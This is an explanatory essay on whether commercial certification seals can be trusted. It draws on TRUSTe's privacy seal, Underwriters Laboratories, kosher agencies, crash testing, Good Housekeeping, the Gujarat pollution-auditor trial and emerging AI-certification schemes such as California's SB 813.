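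The models above treat product quality as fixed, so they cannot show whether certification improves it. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) finds that when sellers can choose how good to make their products, a monopoly certifier raises quality, though not as far as full information would. So even a certifier that cares only about profit can benefit buyers, but none of these models shows that its commercial success is a sign that it does. Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues describe a certifier that makes money from information with no social value, and they warn against treating a large and profitable certification industry as proof that buyers benefit.

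### TRUSTe's privacy seal

TRUSTe has offered websites a privacy seal since about June 1997, according to the legal news site JD Supra. Its co-founders included Esther Dyson and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. The companies behind it were trustworthy, by Edelman's account, and they wanted private certification instead of the privacy rules that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, was threatening to impose. In 1999 the FTC endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation.

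A website paid up to $7,999 a year for TRUSTe's seal and largely assessed itself. It had to disclose how it collected and used personal information, certify its own practices and take part in TRUSTe's Watchdog complaints process. At first TRUSTe required only that a site have a privacy policy, whatever the policy allowed. Some later requirements repeated existing duties. For example, US law already required sites to let people unsubscribe from marketing emails, and credit card networks already required them to encrypt card numbers.

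TRUSTe relied heavily on users to report violations, but it concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 onwards required a member to change its practices or privacy statement. None led to an on-site audit or the loss of a seal. Edelman cites a TRUSTe fact sheet that listed two revocations in ten years. TRUSTe's terms and conditions forbade users to rely on its certifications.

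Some of TRUSTe's founders lost patience. The Electronic Frontier Foundation told the FTC in 1999 that it was time to move away from strict self-regulation. Dyson later called TRUSTe "a little too corporate" and said it lacked the "moral courage" to criticise violations.

### Testing the seal against half a million websites

Edelman used SiteAdvisor's ratings to compare TRUSTe's members with other sites among roughly half a million of the most popular on the web. SiteAdvisor's software counted junk mail, installed each site's programs on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. It also looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites. Here, an unsound site is one that failed these tests.

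Of the sites with TRUSTe's seal, 874 were sound and 50 unsound. Of those without it, 515,309 were sound and 13,148 unsound. The table applies the Bayes test to these figures and to those for BBBOnLine, a rival privacy seal. BBBOnLine came from the Better Business Bureau (BBB), a network of local bodies that handle complaints about businesses.

| Seal | Sound sites with the seal | Unsound sites with the seal | Share of all sound sites | Share of all unsound sites |
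|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 874 | 50 | 0.17% | 0.38% |
| BBBOnLine | 284 | 3 | 0.06% | 0.02% |

TRUSTe's seal fails the test, because unsound sites were 2.2 times as likely as sound ones to carry it. A visitor who saw the seal should therefore have become less confident that the site was sound. Most sites with the seal were sound, but the share was lower than among sites without it, 94.6% compared with 97.5%.

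Edelman used a probit model, a type of regression for yes-or-no outcomes, to check whether something other than the seal could explain the gap. Popular sites might be both safer and more likely to apply for a seal, and commercial sites might differ from charities. Controlling for traffic and for .com and .org addresses moved the coefficient on the seal from −0.356 to −0.276, and it was still highly significant. A more serious possibility is that TRUSTe's members ran more complicated sites, with more features that could fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Among sites that offered downloads or asked for email addresses, the coefficient was −0.187, still negative and statistically significant, though less strongly so. Coefficients from different samples are only roughly comparable, but complexity may well account for part of the original gap.

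TRUSTe's membership also got worse over time. Edelman found that unsound sites made up none of its 28 members in January 1998, 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. The 1998 figure means little, because even at the 2006 rate one would expect only about one unsound site among 28. The near-doubling after 2000 is better evidence, but Edelman had no record of how sites behaved in earlier years, so he judged them all by their current conduct. If some early members were unsound and later reformed, the early figures are too low.

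### BBBOnLine's stricter programme

BBBOnLine had about three dozen rules on privacy policies and site practices. Applicants also had to belong to their local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in detail, whereas TRUSTe mostly accepted their self-assessments. Of the sites with the BBBOnLine seal, 1% were unsound, compared with 2.5% of the sites without it.

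The evidence for BBBOnLine is much weaker than the evidence against TRUSTe. It rests on finding three unsound sites when about seven would be expected, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Edelman writes that the favourable result also holds among complex sites, but that coefficient is negative in the published table. It is safer to conclude that BBBOnLine avoided TRUSTe's clear failure than that it worked well.

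BBBOnLine charged up to $7,000 a year, not much less than TRUSTe. Both schemes relied on applicants' fees, so the fees alone can't explain why their members differed. The BBB's tradition of self-regulation and its local evaluators, who were close enough to know the applicants, probably helped BBBOnLine.

Strictness limited sales of BBBOnLine's privacy seal. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates by the time of the study, and applicants faced a backlog and slow approval. The BBB then closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because too few sites had joined. Its Reliability seal, which required less scrutiny, had about 50,000 members, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy than sites with the privacy seal. This is a worrying precedent for AI apps, because assessing a chatbot properly takes more work than reading a privacy policy, and a certifier that does the work may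 lose customers to one that doesn't.

### Why a poor seal can stay in business

Edelman offers two explanations for why users and companies hadn't abandoned TRUSTe's seal.

One explanation is that users learn slowly and judge a seal by the sites that carried it in the past. Suppose a scheme starts with 100 members, all sound, and adds 100 each year, of which 40 are unsound. In the second year 80% of members are sound, but users who go by the first year still expect 100%. In the third year the true share is 73% and users expect 80%. As long as the membership keeps getting worse, users trust the seal more than they should, and unsound later members benefit from the reputation of the sound early ones. TRUSTe's history fits this pattern: it began with respected companies, Microsoft and eBay displayed its seal prominently, and sites with more controversial practices joined later.

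Users who learn slowly do catch up once the seal's membership stops getting worse, so this explanation works only for a time. Edelman's other explanation, which can hold indefinitely, is that some users are naive and trust the seal whatever its record. If there are enough of these users, companies will keep buying the seal.

A seal may pay for itself even if few of a site's visitors are naive. Suppose a site with a million visitors a year pays $8,000 for a seal, which persuades 1% of naive visitors to register who otherwise wouldn't have. If each registration is worth $2, the site breaks even when 40% of its visitors are naive. With ten million visitors, it would need only 4%. A site with a million visitors that makes $10 per registration by selling users' details would need only 8%. Unsound sites can therefore have more reason than sound ones to buy the seal, even at the same fee.

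Some evidence suggests that sellers gain from seals. Edelman cites work by Baye and Morgan on price-comparison websites, where merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers. Hundreds of companies also renewed their TRUSTe certification year after year. An AI certifier backed by a respected profession or university could start with the trust its sponsor already has, so its first members wouldn't need to build trust in the seal. The sponsor would have more to lose if the seal were bad, but users might take years to notice.

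### TRUSTe's reply

When Edelman released a first version of the study in 2006, TRUSTe rejected its conclusions in the blog post *TRUSTe Certifications and Online Trust* (TRUSTe, 2006). The company said that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal, and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. It checked members by planting email addresses as well as by handling complaints. It had also publicly expelled Gratis Internet, which the New York Attorney General later sued for selling users' data.

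These claims are compatible with Edelman's result, since a certifier can reject some applicants and still suffer from adverse selection. The point about changes matters more because Edelman's comparison doesn't measure improvement. Carolyn Hodge, defending TRUSTe in the comments under the post, wrote that Edelman's job was to weed out bad companies while TRUSTe's was to make companies change. If the changes were substantial, users of those sites may have benefited even though the seal was a poor guide to which sites were sound. But rewording a privacy policy would also count as a change, and TRUSTe gave no breakdown of the changes. Edelman reports that TRUSTe investigated Gratis after complaints in 2004 and found nothing wrong. The Attorney General's case revealed that Gratis had sold the details of 7.2 million users in violation of its own privacy policy.

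TRUSTe also responded about four sites that Edelman had named. It said two had left the programme: Direct Revenue, which made advertising software that installed itself without consent, and Maxmoolah, whose partners sent a test address 485 emails a week. Webhancer, which made tracking software, would have to submit that software to a new certification scheme. TRUSTe said it had never certified the fourth site, FunWebProducts, and had listed it by mistake. Edelman replied in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that Maxmoolah had held the seal for more than 13 months and Direct Revenue for at least eight, and that Webhancer still had it. The mistaken listing had lasted at least 17 months and apparently covered six sister sites too.

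That mistake can't explain the overall result. Even if all seven sites were among the 50 unsound ones, removing them would leave 4.7% of the sealed sites unsound, still nearly twice the rate among other sites. More than half of the 50 would have to be errors for TRUSTe's members to match the other sites.

TRUSTe's complaint about SiteAdvisor is harder to dismiss. TRUSTe said that SiteAdvisor wasn't an authority on privacy and sometimes erred on the side of calling sites untrustworthy. The rules for TRUSTe's website seal didn't limit software downloads, links or the number of emails a site sent, so a member could fail SiteAdvisor's tests without breaking them. Edelman accepts that the standards differed but argues that users treat such seals as general signs of good conduct. A reader who signed as Lampie similarly complained under TRUSTe's post that the company had treated privacy complaints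 about software from Microsoft, Apple and RealNetworks as outside its scope, and that its website didn't explain what the scope was.

So the study shows that the seal misled people who took it as a general sign of safety, but it is weaker evidence that members broke the promises the seal covered. On privacy, Edelman cites a smaller study by LaRose and Rifon, who scored 200 sites by hand and found that certified sites' policies allowed more invasive data collection than uncertified sites' policies.

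Edelman also sat on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, a for-profit company whose reputation benefits if its tests catch what TRUSTe missed. Edelman disclosed this, and others can easily check the underlying counts, but an independent replication would be useful.

### The FTC's case against TRUSTe

In November 2014, fifteen years after endorsing privacy seals, the FTC announced a settlement with TRUSTe, which ran the best-known one, over charges that it had deceived consumers. TRUSTe said on its website that it recertified every company with its seal each year. According to the FTC's complaint, it had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. A site can change its practices after it gets a seal, so a missed review leaves users relying on an assessment that may be out of date.

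The complaint also concerned TRUSTe's status. TRUSTe started as a non-profit and became a for-profit company in 2008, but it didn't make its clients update privacy policies that still described it as a non-profit, using wording TRUSTe had supplied. Users who thought a non-profit was vouching for a website were looking at a commercial product. *Feds say Web privacy firm deceived consumers* (Bailey, 2014) quoted the FTC's view that "seals and certifications are persuasive to consumers".

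TRUSTe's chief executive, Chris Babel, responded in a blog post quoted by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the company took its role very seriously. TRUSTe, which now operates as TrustArc and also certifies AI, agreed to pay $200,000. That is less than $200 for each missed review, while a single website could pay TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year.

The FTC (2015) reported in March that its commissioners had approved the final order by five votes to none. The order barred TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process or its corporate status, and each future violation could cost it up to $16,000. For its work under the US rules on children's online privacy, TRUSTe also had to report to the FTC in more detail and keep full records for ten years. The announced terms did not require TRUSTe to make the seal's criteria stricter or compensate people who had trusted it.

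## The case that it depends on who pays and who is liable

TRUSTe and BBBOnLine were both funded by applicants' fees, yet only TRUSTe's seal clearly attracted untrustworthy websites. People who take the third position think a certifier can take applicants' money and stay strict if someone other than the applicant can discover that it approved a bad product and penalize it.

Suppose a certifier has 1,000 customers who each pay $5,000 a year, and one whose product is weak will leave if refused approval. Refusing costs the certifier $5,000, while approving risks a scandal that would cost it a year's income, $5 million. The certifier is better off financially if it refuses when the chance of a scandal is above 1 in 1,000. Approval has an expected cost of $50,000 if the chance is 1 in 100, but only $500 if it is 1 in 10,000, in which case a certifier that cares only about money will approve. TRUSTe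 was probably closer to this last case, given its small settlement with the FTC.

Outsiders can make bad approvals more likely to be discovered, as insurers do when they investigate fires. They can increase what the certifier loses when a bad approval is discovered, as courts do when they award damages. They can also pay for the testing themselves, so that the tester doesn't risk losing an applicant's business.

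### Fire insurers and Underwriters Laboratories

Fires were common in American cities in the late nineteenth century, and the Chicago fire of 1871 alone destroyed more than 17,000 buildings. Lytton (2014), in *Competitive Third-Party Regulation*, describes how fire insurers responded by paying for research into what made buildings burn. In 1895 their national board funded William Henry Merrill, an engineer who ran 75 tests that year on a budget of $3,000. Two years later he sent insurers and city fire officials a list of approved fittings and electrical devices. The insurers had good reason to want an accurate list because they had to pay if a bad fitting started a fire.

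Merrill's organisation, which became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), stopped depending on insurers' money in 1916 and has relied on manufacturers' fees ever since. But insurers made cover conditional on UL-approved building materials, local governments wrote UL's standards into their building codes, and many trade associations required members to get UL certification. A manufacturer might have found a more lenient laboratory, but that laboratory's approval was of little use unless insurers and building officials accepted it too.

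Insurers could also catch UL's mistakes. When they investigated a fire, they looked for products UL shouldn't have certified and standards that were too low, and they reported their findings to UL and to each other. They also sat with government engineers on the councils that had to approve UL's test results. UL removed some temptations itself by charging the same fee whether a product passed or failed, banning gifts from clients and, in larger regions, moving its inspectors between routes.

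Fees can even lead a certifier to inspect more, because it earns money from visits that a public agency would have to fund from its budget. Lytton draws here on Ross Cheit's study of private safety standards in the 1970s and 1980s, which found that UL inspected factories at least four times a year. Cheit thought inspection income and the threat of lawsuits kept testing laboratories careful. Most of the standards in the study were reasonable, and the rest were more often too strict than too lax.

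Strict certification standards aren't always good, and some manufacturers complained that UL set high ones to favour their competitors. It is also hard to say how many fires UL prevented. Lytton relies on historians' general judgement that UL contributed significantly to preventing them, and accepts that nobody has an objective benchmark for UL's standards.

Lytton also chose UL because it succeeded, so we can't use its history to judge how often applicant-pays certification works. Lytton's article opens with a failed private audit, which rated the Peanut Corporation of America "superior" shortly before the company's products caused a salmonella outbreak that killed nine people. Federal inspectors then found dead rodents, holes in the roof and pools of stagnant water.

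### Kosher certifiers that check each other

Lytton's other success is kosher certification, which started badly in the United States. In 1925 New York City's markets department estimated that 40% of the meat sold there as kosher was not. By the late 1930s the city and the state together had 16 full-time inspectors for 18,000 kosher food businesses. Kosher meat cost more to produce and looked the same as other meat, so a dishonest butcher could charge the higher price with little fear of discovery. Kosher status is a credence quality, like an app's treatment of private conversations.

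Packaged food made kosher certification cheaper, since periodic visits to one factory could cover hundreds of thousands of packets. It also changed who paid the inspectors. Food companies had often paid local rabbis directly. From 1950, Rabbi Alexander Rosenberg built up the Orthodox Union's (OU) certification service, which collected the fees centrally and paid its inspectors fixed salaries. Companies still paid for certification, but an inspector no longer lost income by refusing a product. The OU certified 184 products in 1945 and more than 2,500 by 1970.

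The most unusual safeguard in kosher certification is that agencies have a reason to check each other's work. An agency that certifies ice cream has to decide whether to accept another agency's certificate for the vanilla extract. If the extract turns out not to be kosher, neither is the ice cream, and the agency that certified the ice cream has to explain the mistake to its own customers. So agencies examine each other's standards and inspections closely. Most certify both ingredients and finished foods, so they review other agencies and are reviewed in turn. A lax agency risks having rivals reject its certificates, which would keep its clients from selling ingredients to the companies those rivals certify.

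Some buyers also watch closely for labelling errors. More than 12 million Americans buy food because it is kosher, and about 8% of them, roughly a million people, are religious Jews. Many of these read ingredient lists, call an agency if a product labelled as free of milk lists a dairy ingredient, and pass warnings on through synagogues and websites. The other 92%, who may want kosher food for health reasons or because they are vegetarian, benefit from these checks without having to do them themselves.

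A scandal at one certification agency can hurt the others, so they have reason to help repair the damage as well as to exploit it. Lytton's *Scandal and Self-Correction in Kosher Food* discusses what followed a scandal at Doheny, a kosher meat business in Los Angeles. Doheny's certifier quickly lost some accounts to its main local rival, The Forward reported, and it called in auditors from the OU to restore its reputation. The OU reportedly did the audit for free.

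The figures on accuracy are encouraging. Each year the OU certifies half a million products, investigates about 500 cases of questionable use of its symbol, and acts on about 50. These figures come from the OU itself and cover only the cases it learned of. New York State's records are more independent. Between 2005 and 2010, its inspectors made more than 3,700 visits to nearly 900 factories and found four violations of the kosher fraud law.

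Religious duty probably explains part of this record. Many kosher inspectors believe that causing another Jew to eat forbidden food is a grievous sin, and an AI certifier can't count on a motive that strong. But commercial pressures matter too, and they show that a seal can work even when sellers pay for it. In a talk that WHYY covered in *Limits of federal regulation*, Lytton said the bond-rating agencies failed before the 2008 financial crisis because sellers paid them. Food companies also pay the OU, so payment by sellers can't be the whole explanation. Unlike the bond-rating agencies, kosher agencies have rivals and customers who check their work and can stop accepting it.

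### Crash tests that carmakers don't order

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US non-profit that car insurers fund, goes further than UL or the OU because it doesn't require carmakers to apply. It buys cars, crashes them and publishes ratings from good to poor, so a carmaker can't keep a poor result private.

This prevents the adverse selection that undermined TRUSTe's seal, because carmakers can't decide whether to join the scheme based on how good their cars are.

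Insurers have a financial reason to fund crash tests and to want accurate ratings. Suppose an insurer covers a million cars, and safer designs would reduce its injury claims by $15 a car each year. It would save $15 million a year, more than enough to fund many crash tests. No single driver would gain enough to fund them. Flattering ratings would cost the insurer money, because it would keep paying for injuries that safer designs could prevent. But insurers have less reason to test for harms that other people pay for.

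In *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026), Bruce Reed, head of AI at the non-profit Common Sense Media, credits crash testing with a "race to the top" among carmakers and notes that the US traffic fatality rate is now the second lowest on record. The low rate is weak evidence for ratings in particular, since seat-belt laws, better roads and better emergency medicine have also saved lives. But a carmaker has an obvious reason to redesign a car after a bad result that every buyer can look up.

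### Good Housekeeping's refund and its day in court

Good Housekeeping magazine needed advertisers' money, but it also needed readers to trust the advertisements. *The Good Housekeeping Seal of Approval* (Strach and Russell, 2003) reports that the magazine began testing household products in 1902, charging their makers a fee, and soon accepted advertising only for products that passed. It backed the advertisements with a money-back guarantee, and in 1909 it introduced the seal. At first, a maker could earn the seal without advertising in the magazine.

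The magazine reportedly turned down $196,000 of the $240,000 in advertising offered during the testing institute's first year. Strach and Russell take this figure from a February 1940 trade journal, published while the magazine was defending itself against the FTC, so it may be biased in the magazine's favor. Still, a publisher that wanted to keep its readers' loyalty for decades had some reason to give up income from ads for bad products.

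By the 1930s that reason no longer seemed enough. The magazine carried advertisements for a cosmetic that would supposedly make pores invisible and a medicine that would supposedly destroy the "pimple germ" in sixty seconds. Time's *Embarrassed Housekeeper* called it by far the most prosperous Hearst magazine and attributed this to the advertising that its seals and guarantee brought in. In August 1939 the FTC filed a complaint, charging that the seals and guarantees were misleading and that the magazine had published grossly exaggerated claims.

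The case lasted 21 months, and each side called more than 100 witnesses. The FTC's main witnesses included the publisher of the Ladies' Home Journal and the editor of McCall's, whose magazines competed with Good Housekeeping and had carried some of the same advertisements. According to Time's *Tested & Not Approved*, the order, issued in May 1941, required the magazine to test more thoroughly and allowed it to issue only guarantees of a full refund or replacement. Strach and Russell write that the FTC also found that readers thought the magazine guaranteed that a product would do what the advertisement promised, when the guarantee had covered only how the product was built and what it contained. The magazine now had to state such limits clearly. Consumers Union, which campaigned for buyers, used the heading "Crime without Punishment" for its account of the order.

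Good Housekeeping changed the seal's wording from "tested and approved" to a promise of replacement or refund. It also stopped giving the seal to products it didn't advertise, which tied the seal more closely to the magazine's income. Regulation made the seal's claims more accurate without making the magazine more independent as a certifier.

A refund promise gives a certifier something to lose. If 100,000 people buy a $10 appliance and one in twenty asks for the money back, a magazine that promised refunds loses $50,000. But the promise works poorly when buyers can't see the fault, because they don't ask for refunds. It also does little to prevent injuries that cost far more than the product.

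An injury of that kind led to the California Court of Appeal's *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969). Hanberry bought a pair of shoes with the Good Housekeeping seal, slipped on a vinyl kitchen floor the same day and was severely injured. She sued Hearst and others, saying she had relied on the seal and that Hearst had either not tested the shoes or tested them carelessly.

The trial court dismissed the claims against Hearst, but the appeal court revived the one for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information. The judges reasoned that Hearst had lent its reputation to the sale of a product for its own gain, had presented itself as a disinterested expert, and could foresee that people would buy the shoes because of the seal. They concluded that Hearst owed those buyers ordinary care in deciding which products got the seal. Hearst argued that calling the shoes "good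 ones" was only an opinion, but the judges replied that an expert endorser can be liable for careless opinions too. They also said the promise of a refund did not limit what Hearst might owe for an injury.

The court refused to go further and make Hearst pay even if it had been careful. It reasoned that Hearst had at most claimed to test samples, so it shouldn't be liable for a manufacturing defect in one pair. The court decided only that Hanberry's case could proceed. For that purpose it assumed her allegations were true, and it didn't find that Hearst had been careless.

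Later courts have made little use of this duty. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal described Hanberry's case as the only reported California decision to hold a publisher liable for a product advertised in its magazine. In 2021 the same court considered a claim about chicken certified as humanely treated. The law firm Severson explains that the buyer couldn't rely on the rule that helped Hanberry because the buyer had suffered no physical injury. People without a physical injury can sometimes sue over false business information, but only if they belong to the limited group it was meant for.

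By this reasoning, a certifier would probably be liable for carelessly testing how a chatbot generally handles a crisis. It would be less likely to be liable for a single terrible reply from a chatbot it had tested properly, since that resembles the one bad pair of shoes. A user physically harmed after trusting a seal would have a much stronger case than one whose intimate conversations had leaked. The threat of a lawsuit should therefore put more pressure on certifiers of mental-health apps than on sellers of privacy seals.

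### Testing AI products without an application

The closest AI counterpart to the crash-test institute is the Youth AI Safety Institute, which Common Sense Media launched on 5 May 2026. Common Sense Media (2026), which has long rated films, games and apps for parents, said that it had modelled the approach on independent crash tests. The institute has an annual budget of $20 million, according to Hendrix. It plans to set standards for AI that children use, test products against them and publish the results. It will also release tests that developers can run on their own models.

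A tester that doesn't need applicants can publish unfavorable ratings, as Common Sense Media's earlier ratings show. Hendrix reports that the organization rated Claude a "moderate risk", ChatGPT-5 a "high risk", and Grok and AI mental-health chatbots an "unacceptable risk". No developer would pay to display an "unacceptable risk" rating, so parents would never see one in a voluntary seal scheme.

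The AI-testing institute gets its money from a different kind of source than the crash-test institute does. Its funders include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest, as well as philanthropists and foundations. Common Sense Media's *We're crash-testing AI* acknowledges that some funders make products the institute tests, and describes two main safeguards. The institute alone is responsible for its standards, research and evaluations, and has full editorial control over what it publishes. A conflict-of-interest policy also keeps current employees and affiliates of funders and partner organisations off its board of advisers. Reed told Hendrix that the companies have no say in the tests, the results or what the institute publishes.

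These safeguards address direct interference, but a funder can still stop giving. The published lists of funders don't include amounts, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $20 million would be lost if the AI companies left. A car insurer loses money when a crash test is too generous, but an AI company loses nothing when its own product is rated too generously. The early ratings show no obvious favouritism, since products from both Anthropic and OpenAI were rated as having risks. But those assessments came before the institute opened, so a harsh rating of a major funder's new product would be stronger evidence of independence.

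Consumer Reports, the American non-profit that tests consumer goods, is at a much earlier stage. It has been working with Stanford's Digital Economy Lab on AI agents that act for consumers, for example by shopping or sorting out a problem after a purchase. Such an agent might claim to look for the best deal while steering its user towards a company that pays for the referral. Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* describes a workshop, held with the GliaNet Alliance, on a possible "Loyal Agent" mark.

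The participants disagreed about whether an agent should earn the mark just by not harming its user, or whether it should also have to promote the user's interests, as a lawyer or trustee must. Some wanted three levels of loyalty and others a pass or fail. They also considered several possible certifiers, including Consumer Reports itself and a new professional association. The workshop ended with plans to compare existing technical standards, write a handbook and study which marks work for consumers. None of its five next steps would settle who pays the certifier. If Consumer Reports charged the companies behind the agents, it would create the conflict of interest that independent product testing is supposed to avoid.

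### State-approved verifiers and the value of a legal shield

Several American states are considering another arrangement, in which the state approves private verifiers to assess AI systems. As with UL, a public body decides whose assessments count. The most developed example is California's SB 813, which became law in September 2026 after its sponsors changed it substantially.

The biggest changes concern a certificate's effect in court. If a certified chatbot injured a user and the user sued the developer, the case would have been quite different under each of the three versions.

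| Version of SB 813 | Effect of the certificate or audit in the user's lawsuit |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | A defence to liability, except for intentional misconduct |
| Later draft | The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care, but the user can prove otherwise |
| Law of September 2026 | The audit is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case |

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) says the first version of the bill would have created an "immunity shield". The committee warned that immunity weakens the incentive to take care and leaves injured people to bear losses they didn't cause. It also noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers. The bill required certifiers to be independent of the AI industry, but it set no threshold for independence and let them audit their own. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) tracks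 the later drafts, in which the immunity became a presumption of reasonable care and then disappeared.

One argument for a shield is that it gives developers a strong reason to seek certification, and the original bill would have required them to show "heightened care" to get it. If the certifiers had been strict, fewer people might have been hurt. But a shield is worth more to the developers of riskier apps. Suppose an unsound app has a 10% chance each year of causing $5 million in damages, and a sound one has a 1% chance. Full immunity is then worth $500,000 a year to the unsound app's developer and $50,000 to the sound app's developer. Both would want the certificate even if no user ever looked at it, but the unsound app's developer would pay up to ten times as much. The shield would therefore encourage adverse selection and remove one of the outside pressures that might have kept the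 certifier strict.

The final law avoids this and is much more modest. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to work out how it will choose "independent verification organizations". It must also develop procedures for suspending or removing them for reasons including conflicts of interest. No developer has to hire a verifier, and the state doesn't endorse the systems they assess. A verifier may charge the company it assesses market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

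UL had a similar rule about fees. Such a rule stops a company from buying a pass outright, but a company that gets a bad report can still go to another verifier the next year. A trial with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat took the choice of auditor away from the companies. SB 813 still lets companies choose their verifier. It also has no rule on whether an injured user can sue the verifier, so an injured Californian would have to rely on general law, such as Hanberry's case.

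Other states have mostly moved more slowly. Virginia's law of April 2026 only orders a study of such verifiers, according to Fathom (2026), and Connecticut's law sets up a voluntary pilot. An Ohio bill would license verifiers and give developers who complete the process a rebuttable presumption in court, according to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing. A witness at the hearing compared the plan to UL and expected public schools and health-care purchasers to be early users.

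Compulsory audits would put more pressure on developers, but legislators have found them hard to pass. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) reported in July that California had never enacted an independent audit requirement for AI, despite several attempts. A 2025 law on companion chatbots requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, but legislators removed a provision for regular outside audits that was in an earlier draft. Business groups opposing another bill argued, with some justification, that AI auditing barely existed as a profession and had no settled standards for audits or auditors.

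Two more California bills, AB 2023 and SB 1119, were before the legislature in July and would require yearly audits of companion chatbots. They would matter more to ordinary users than the audit bill that Illinois legislators passed this year. The Illinois bill covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and focuses on catastrophic risks, so a small company could sell a manipulative companion app without being subject to it.

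### Which outside pressures a free chatbot app faces

Public testing is the easiest of these pressures to apply to a free chatbot. A crash-test institute has to buy and destroy cars, but anyone can open an account and send a chatbot a thousand messages about self-harm. Common Sense Media already does such testing without the developers' permission. This approach suits crisis handling better than privacy, because outsiders can learn much less about what a company does with stored conversations and usually need its cooperation to assess that.

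A public tester could also do for app seals what fire investigators did for UL. It could take apps that already carry another organisation's seal, test the qualities the seal covers and publish the failures. In the calculation at the start, this would raise the chance that a careless approval is discovered. It would work only if the certifier then lost something, because the certifier could carry on as before if users ignored the results and developers kept paying.

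Courts and regulators can impose a loss on a certifier, but neither has been quick or predictable. The FTC acted against Good Housekeeping thirty years after the magazine's first seal, and against TRUSTe about eight years after the earliest missed reviews cited in its complaint. Refunds gave Good Housekeeping a direct cost, but they wouldn't help people who paid nothing for an app. A certifier could promise a fixed sum to users of a sealed app that broke its privacy policy, but users would have to discover the violation before they could claim the money.

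The insurers' role would be harder to reproduce. An insurer that pays for a burned building wants to know what caused the fire, so it investigates. When a chatbot makes a lonely person lonelier, there may be no claim to investigate. A health insurer might eventually pay for treatment, but it would struggle to trace the cost to one app. Companies that insure developers against lawsuits would have a clearer interest, and could offer lower premiums to developers with a strict seal. But they would care mainly about harms that people can sue over, and a certificate that blocked lawsuits would save them money even if the app was dangerous.

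Someone would also have to fill the building code's role by requiring a seal. Schools and health-care buyers could insist on a particular one, as the Ohio witness expected, and developers who wanted their business would have to earn it. People who download a free companion app at home don't go through these buyers, but an app store could require an independent assessment for companion and mental-health apps. The store would have to choose certifiers for their accuracy, or developers would go to the most lenient one.

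Kosher certification suggests that AI certifiers might monitor each other. Many AI apps run on another company's model, much as ice cream contains another company's vanilla extract. If one certifier assessed the model and another the finished app, the second would have a reason to check the first one's work. At present, a certifier can assess an app without relying on another certifier's work, and it loses little when a rival makes a mistake. Rivals would start to monitor each other only if they had to accept each other's certificates or if users judged all AI seals together.

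Attentive users may be the scarcest thing a certification program needs. Some parents would read a report on a chatbot and warn other parents, and they might help other users the way observant Jews help other buyers of kosher food. But parents can't check how a chatbot handles a crisis as easily as a kosher shopper can find milk in a list of ingredients, so they have to rely on testers.

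## Do fees from the certified company bias the verdict?

TRUSTe, Underwriters Laboratories and the kosher agencies all charged the companies they assessed, but they differed in so many other ways that comparing them can't show how the fees affected their verdicts. A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat comes closer to showing this. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe how they and the state's pollution regulator changed how 233 industrial plants got their auditors, while 240 other plants kept the usual system.

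### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. The plant hires an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the regulator. Under the existing safeguards, an auditor could lose its licence over a false report and couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid only about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost an estimated $800. With fees that low, some auditors probably weren't taking all the readings they reported.

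| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about $480 on average | A central fund, a flat $900 in the first year |
| Re-checks | None that auditors knew of | Independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay of $700 to $1,050 depending on accuracy |

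Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the usual system. They found 56% of readings within the legal limits, while the plants' own auditors had reported a share 29 percentage points higher. The gap was wider for airborne dust, where auditors passed 93% of plants and the colleges passed only 41%. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' dust readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Auditors apparently preferred to report readings that would pass without looking too good.

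The reformed system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the reformed system, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest auditors.

Plants with the reformed audits also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator, which often cut off the electricity or threatened closure when a plant polluted at ten times the limit, but seldom did so when the excess was small. The average depends on a few extremely dirty plants, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimated reduction. For seals, this means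 an honest verdict improves products only if failing has consequences for the applicant.

The trial tested all the reforms together, so it doesn't measure the effect of the fee alone. The researchers expected the reforms to depend on each other. Auditors could take higher pay and keep inventing numbers if nobody checked them. Re-checks would achieve little if plants could still hire the most lenient auditor, and random assignment would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of the tests.

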